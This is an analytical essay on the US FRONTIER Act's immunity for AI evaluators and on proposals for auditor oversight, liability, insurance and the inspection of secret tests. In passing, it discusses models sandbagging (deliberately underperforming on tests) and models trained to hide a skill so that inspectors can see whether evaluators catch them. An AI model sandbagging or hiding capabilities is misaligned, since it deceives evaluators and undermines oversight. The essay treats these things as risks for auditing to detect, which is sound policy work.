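The sponsors planned the immunity from the start. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose subjects included workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). According to *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the draft required audits twice a year by state-licensed IVOs and gave the IVOs a liability shield. The July bill moved the licensing to the federal government and kept the shield.

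Other parts changed more. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay comparing the two versions, notes that the July bill cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public registry of large developers. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version's restriction on states is narrower but has no end date. It would bar them from placing new obligations on developers over incident reporting, outside auditing or disclosure of catastrophic risks. That would displace Illinois's audit requirement. California's register might partly survive, because most of its rules apply to auditors.

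Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, called the new version "meaningfully better" in a statement on Capitol Releases, praising its auditing provisions but asking for further improvements. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft did protect whistleblowers, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) in *US Federal*. Dropping those protections matters more because of the immunity. An IVO's own staff are the people most likely to know that a report is false, and injured people would need evidence of this before a court let them request any from the other side.

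Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23 with four cosponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It became H.R. 9925 and went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing AI systems after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

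An OpenAI executive backed parts of the bill, including the independent audits, on September 15 (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). Roll Call reported the same day that Congress was far from a consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The chair of the energy and commerce committee said in September that the bill would no longer advance, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). The House has not voted on it.

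If the FRONTIER Act has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it would have to be reintroduced under a new number and go through committee again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Frank Pallone is expected to chair the energy and commerce committee. Obernolte and Trahan have already released a revised outline. As Faisal describes it, developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue would have to undergo third-party evaluations, and the government could order them to correct serious risks. It is unclear whether the evaluators would still be immune from suit.

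## Proposals for an oversight body and liability rules for AI auditors

The FRONTIER Act would license some evaluators and protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Most researchers who have written about the problem want evaluators to be inspected more closely and to have less protection from lawsuits. The most detailed plan is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of AVERI published in January 2026 with more than forty co-authors. Many of them work at organisations that evaluate models or certify AI products, such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. They know the work well, but their employers would gain from more demand for it.

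### Four levels of audit

The paper sorts audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first level, the auditor spends a few weeks testing one system from the outside and accepts most of what the developer says about it. At the second, the auditor spends months interviewing staff, reading internal records and repeating a sample of the developer's own tests. At the third, the audit lasts for years, and the auditor can examine the inside of every model and any decision the company makes. At the fourth, several independent teams audit continuously and make unannounced visits, which should catch a developer determined to deceive them.

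The paper roughly estimates that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. It recommends the first level for every developer within about a year of the leaders, and the second as a near-term goal for the leaders. The top two levels were not feasible in January, but the paper suggests that with early investment the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year.

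METR's investigation at OpenAI does not fit the scheme neatly, because METR used internal records like those at the second level but had only six days on site. A label would still help readers, because anyone who sees "first level" on a certificate knows that the evaluator could have missed a hidden model or a dishonest answer.

### An auditor of auditors

The idea of copying the PCAOB is older than the paper. When NTIA asked for comments before its 2024 report, some commenters suggested oversight boards that would train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Others wanted listed companies to assess their controls over AI risks every year and have auditors attest to the result, as they already do for financial reporting. The accounting firm PwC, which would be an obvious candidate for the new work, called financial reporting "the gold standard".

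*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit overseer that would write standards for the government to approve, accredit auditors, examine their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also fine auditors or refer serious cases for enforcement. A nonprofit can pay more than the civil service, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controls it.

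That last feature would be hard to put into practice. Some foreign governments kept even the PCAOB's inspectors out for years, and an international overseer would need a law in each country before it could demand records there. Until such laws exist, the paper proposes that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reports on audit quality, published at least quarterly. These reports might embarrass a careless evaluator, but the people writing them could not see the confidential records.

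Accreditation would come in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. The overseer could then withdraw an evaluator's biosecurity endorsement and let it continue with other work. People without accreditation could still help with technical analysis under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole report.

The paper also calls for developers to stop paying their auditors directly, and for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Six developers are due to have hired their own auditors by the same deadline, under an accord that Semafor calls "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

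### Tests that need a public body

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues argue that public bodies, or outside experts they appoint, should do the most sensitive auditing work. They compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe and poorly understood, the information was secret, and the industry had only a few large companies.

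On that basis, they want public bodies to take part directly when tests for critical risks require access to a model's internals, perhaps in teams that also include appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Private firms, overseen by a public body, could audit a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that only require sending the model questions. A country with a large AI industry might need hundreds of public staff, with up to a dozen working on a single threat.

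The comparison shows how governments have arranged audits but, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, does not measure which arrangements work best. Some of their measures are also crude. For example, they judged public concern by counting Google News results. A stronger argument for public testing is that a government evaluator has no fee to lose and may already have staff cleared to see secrets. But an injured person can hardly ever sue a US government evaluator for a careless report, so someone else would have to check its work too.

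### What a careful evaluator would have done

A private evaluator can in principle be sued for negligence. The court would ask what a competent professional would have done, but for dangerous-capability tests there is no agreed answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that the field has no accepted audit criteria that are detailed enough.

Suppose a model fails all 50 weapons tasks an evaluator gives it, with three attempts at each. After an attack, the victims' expert says that a careful evaluator would have switched off the safety filters, given the model better tools and checked for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The evaluator's expert replies, perhaps also correctly, that hardly anyone had the access or money to do all that.

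Common practice is not a complete defence. In a well-known 1932 case, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most tugs had none. But it is much easier for a judge to see that a tug needs a radio than to decide how many attempts a model should get at each task.

Some mistakes would fall below any standard, such as testing the wrong version of a model or reporting tests that never took place. The four levels could add to that list, because an evaluator that sells a second-level audit without repeating any of the developer's tests has not done the work that level requires.

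Strict liability would make evaluators pay for false certificates however careful they had been. Langenbucher argues that this does not suit AI gatekeepers because the laws are new and vague, experts still dispute basic concepts such as fairness, and new firms have no reputation to lose and may compete by being lenient. Insurers could not easily predict claims, and evaluators afraid of liability would demand needless precautions. Gatekeepers also usually see only part of a system, so others can often prevent harm at lower cost. The public, however, tends to read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product.

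The argument about access is strong. The argument about unsettled rules is less convincing, because a court applying strict liability does not have to decide what care required. The lack of a settled standard of care is a bigger problem for negligence, the rule that would remain. A firm with no reputation to lose also seems to need the threat of liability more than others do.

Victims also have to show that careful work would probably have prevented the harm, and this depends on what the developer would have done. Suppose there is an 80% chance that better tests would have revealed the danger, a 70% chance that the developer would then have added a safeguard, and a 70% chance that the safeguard would have stopped the attacker. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is only

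0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 39%

On those figures the victims lose, because most civil courts require more than 50%.

The developer may also have changed the system after the test by adding a tool or relaxing a filter. Or the evaluator may have tested the main product while the attacker used a riskier version built for a particular customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls mistakes like these "abstraction errors", because the audit's correct findings about one part don't hold for the company as a whole. An evaluator could argue in court that its findings were correct for the part it examined.

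### A billion-dollar loss and a $20 million evaluator

Even victims who can prove all this may collect very little. Suppose an evaluator has $20 million in assets and insurance, like Calder in the nerve agent example, and its carelessness contributes to a $1 billion loss. If the court holds it liable for everything, the victims recover 2% of their loss from it and the evaluator goes bankrupt. Let r be the extra chance of a disaster and a successful claim that comes from skipping some tests, D the damages and A the most the evaluator can pay. The expected cost of skipping the tests is

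r × (the smaller of D and A)

If r is one in a thousand, that comes to $10,000 for damages of $10 million and $20,000 for damages of $20 million. It stays at $20,000 for damages of $100 million or $1 billion, because an award of $21 million would already have closed the firm.

If the tests cost $200,000, they are worth running for society because they prevent an expected loss of $1 million, but the evaluator saves money by skipping them. More generally, liability will lead this evaluator to run only tests that prevent at least $50 of expected harm per dollar of cost.

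The real incentive may be even weaker. If insurance provides $15 million of the $20 million, the evaluator can lose only $5 million of its own money, and its expected cost falls to $5,000. An insurer could restore some of the incentive by checking the evaluator's work or charging careful evaluators less, but only if it can tell which ones are careful. An evaluator might also put its riskiest jobs in a separate company with almost no assets.

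By contrast, suppose an overseer inspects three in ten finished jobs at random, can tell when tests were skipped, and fines the evaluator $1 million if they were. The expected fine for skipping tests is $300,000, which is enough to make them worth running. A fine that the evaluator can pay and has a good chance of facing deters it far more than a billion-dollar judgment that will probably never come.

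### Remedies for a careless certificate

The table applies several rules to the same evaluator, which has $5 million of its own and $15 million of insurance. In each case, the evaluator was careless but honest, and the victims can prove the carelessness.

| Rule | What the evaluator loses | What the victims receive from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Everything it owns | $20 million |
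| Compulsory insurance of $100 million | Everything it owns | $105 million |
| Liability capped at $10 million | Higher premiums | $10 million |
| Proportionate liability, with 10% of the blame | Everything it owns, because its share is $100 million | $20 million |
| Liability only for fraud | Nothing | Nothing |
| Personal signature by the lead evaluator | Nothing extra, but the signer's career may suffer | Nothing extra |
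| Six-month suspension | Half a year's fees | Nothing |

Compulsory insurance is the most helpful proposal for victims if the policy covers their claims. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to be insured, but Langenbucher thinks this insurance is more likely meant for claims by the developer that hired them. A law for evaluators should state whose claims the policy must pay.

A $20 million cap would not reduce what these victims recover, since they could not have collected more anyway, and it would give insurers a maximum loss on which to base premiums. But a large accounting firm could pay far more than $20 million, so the same cap would spare it damages it could afford. The cap should therefore rise with the evaluator's size. Germany has long capped what auditors owe the companies they audit. After the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company with fraudulent accounts, the German government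 raised the caps and removed them for gross negligence. That exception would be sensible for AI evaluators too.

Proportionate liability makes each party pay only for its own share of the blame. It would hardly help an evaluator after a billion-dollar loss, but it matters for smaller losses. An evaluator that has $20 million and is 10% to blame for a $50 million loss would owe $5 million. If the court could instead make either party pay in full and the developer were bankrupt, the evaluator could lose all $20 million.

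A fraud-only rule lets the careless evaluator in the table escape liability. The rule becomes more useful if the certificate has to describe the work, for example by stating which model version the evaluator tested and how many tasks it ran. A false description is easier to prove than a bad judgment about danger, as the BDO case showed. EU law takes a middle position by letting investors sue credit rating agencies for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct.

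Requiring a personal signature is meant to make individuals inside the audit firm accountable, because their interests may differ from the firm's. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign has improved results. It also warns that a lead auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work. A signature would probably matter more if an overseer could strike the signer from a register.

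An overseer can credibly threaten to suspend an evaluator even when there are too few evaluators to close one permanently, though suspension does not compensate anyone. For example, the overseer could bar a careless evaluator from taking new clients for six months, or from biosecurity work until it fixes the problem.

### Putting an insurer in charge

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-authored the paper, has since proposed a different arrangement, in which the law would require developers to buy insurance against the harm they cause (Weil, 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). The insurer could then hire the evaluator, which would work for a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. Weil's model is Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment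 could cause fires.

This would deal with the evaluator's conflict of interest more directly than most other proposals, but insurers might not do the job well. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point to two decades of insurance against hacking. Companies kept most attacks quiet, so insurers had little data. When ransomware surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. They often assessed clients by questionnaire, because a thorough inspection might have driven those clients to a competitor. They also set most premiums by revenue or industry, so companies with better security often paid no less.

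Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and that they can charge more when a risk is unclear. This shows that insurers can set a price, but not that the price will reward a developer for being careful. The record of cyber insurance is better evidence on that point. Insurers are also backing away from AI. The law firm Fenwick reports that the body that drafts standard American policies introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability cover in January 2026. A developer can still buy special cover, but a law that requires insurance depends on insurers being willing to sell it.

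Weil concedes that very large disasters would bankrupt the insurer too, so it has little more reason than a paid auditor to worry about them. For those risks, Weil proposes adding public oversight, disclosure of insurers' risk assessments and liability for false assessments. Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. A secret test for biological weapons mostly concerns risks of this kind, for which an insurer would be least useful.

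### Protection for honest bad news

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that evaluators may avoid the most dangerous models for fear of lawsuits. In its example, a developer sues over an honest report that led to a public backlash or a fall in the developer's share price. The paper recommends "safe harbors", laws that protect evaluators who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. To be protected, an evaluator would have to show that it met these conditions. The laws would also bar developers from retaliating by suspending an evaluator's accounts, and developers could promise this in their contracts without waiting for a law.

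The paper warns against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit covered. It warns even more strongly against shielding developers, arguing that broad immunity in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. Weil describes a pilot scheme in Connecticut that offers less protection, in which certification will help a company in court but not shield it completely.

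The case for protecting AI auditors from lawsuits by the developer is much stronger than the case for protecting them from lawsuits by victims. A safe harbor that blocks only the developer's claims would correct the imbalance that worried the German court in the PIP litigation, without limiting injured people's right to sue. The FRONTIER Act's immunity does nearly the opposite, protecting auditors mainly from injured people's claims.

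### How to inspect a secret test

An inspector has to see the questions, the model's answers and the scoring, and each additional person who sees them could leak them. People inside the PCAOB leaked its inspection plans to KPMG. An overseer could vet its inspectors as governments vet people who handle state secrets, make them work on site or on monitored devices, and give each one only part of the material. It could also bar them from working for a developer or evaluator for a year or two after they leave.

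The full transcripts must be kept until reviewers arrive, along with whatever else a second team would need to repeat the test, including a frozen copy of the model. METR could not question the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had already cut off access to it.

A developer that forbids copying could store the record in its own building. On the day of signing, the evaluator would compute a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and send only the code to the overseer. Inspectors could later check that the files still matched. This check would have caught KPMG's late changes to its papers, but it would not catch a record that was false from the start. The developer should face a penalty if the files disappear.

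Inspectors could begin by checking a few transcripts. If an evaluator skipped 40 of 200 questions and invented the scores, an inspector who asks for the transcripts behind ten randomly chosen scores has about a 90% chance of picking at least one invented score. To catch invented transcripts as well, a second team would have to rerun some of the questions on the frozen model. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests having a separate auditor repeat a whole audit with the same access. Hardware that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets would make this safer, but in January it had worked only on small models outside commercial use.

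These checks can show whether the evaluator ran the tests, but they show less about whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. Medical laboratories in the United States have to analyse samples whose contents the examiner already knows. An AI overseer could do something similar by training models to hide a harmless skill and recording how many of them each evaluator caught. The results would help readers estimate how often an evaluator passes a model it should have failed. Ten trials would be too few, because an evaluator that misses a third of such models would still catch at least nine of the ten about 10% of the time.

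The overseer could publish each evaluator's name, the number of jobs inspected, how many had enough evidence for their conclusions, and any penalty, without revealing test questions or scores. But if an evaluator has only three clients, reporting even one unsupported opinion may let an attacker guess which model to target. The overseer could therefore tell the developer and the government immediately and the public after a fixed period, whether or not the developer had repaired the model by then. The PCAOB's rule, which lets a firm keep some criticisms private permanently by fixing the problem, would leave readers with too little information.

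Langenbucher proposes that evaluators publish more about their methods, describing in general terms what they test and how, while giving each company only a certificate or a compact score. Langenbucher accepts that competitors could copy the published methods. For dangerous capabilities, an attacker might use even a compact score to identify the most useful model, so a plain pass with the audit level attached would be safer.

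### Money, capture and newcomers

Inspection on this scale would cost $60 million a year if the overseer employed 200 people at $300,000 each, including overheads. Split among six developers, that would be $10 million each, or 0.2% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue. For a start-up with $10 million in revenue, even a first-level audit would cost 3% to 6% of revenue. This is a good reason to charge by revenue and to keep the deeper audits for the largest developers.

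The risk of capture is harder to answer, because the overseer would depend on a small industry for its fees, information and many of its recruits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes varied funding and a board with many outsiders, which would help. But a government can also weaken an overseer, as the PCAOB's troubles in 2025 show. Weil raises a more basic objection. Lawmakers want private verifiers because governments lack expertise, but an overseer needs the same expertise to judge the verifiers.

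This is partly right, because deciding whether a new kind of test is good enough takes people as skilled as those who designed it. But checking whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported is much easier, and an overseer could start with that while it recruits them.

There are few AI experts to recruit as auditors, and many own shares in the companies they would examine. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and requiring the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Former employees could advise on narrow technical points, and academics could train as part-time auditors. The usual test of financial independence is also hard to apply to AI evaluators. Other professions often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. If an evaluator's only clients were six developers paying equal fees, each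 would supply 16.7% of the total. The paper suggests the limit for AI may have to be higher.

These rules could hurt small evaluators most. If an insurer charged 2% for $20 million of cover, the premium would be $400,000 a year, about the price of a first-level audit. Large accounting firms could easily afford that, but a nonprofit that takes no fees could not pass the cost on to clients. The paper proposes letting specialists work as subcontractors to an accredited lead auditor. That would keep their skills in use but let the large firms decide which specialists get work. An overseer could instead accredit a three-person biology team for biology alone and buy one insurance policy for all the small evaluators it inspects.
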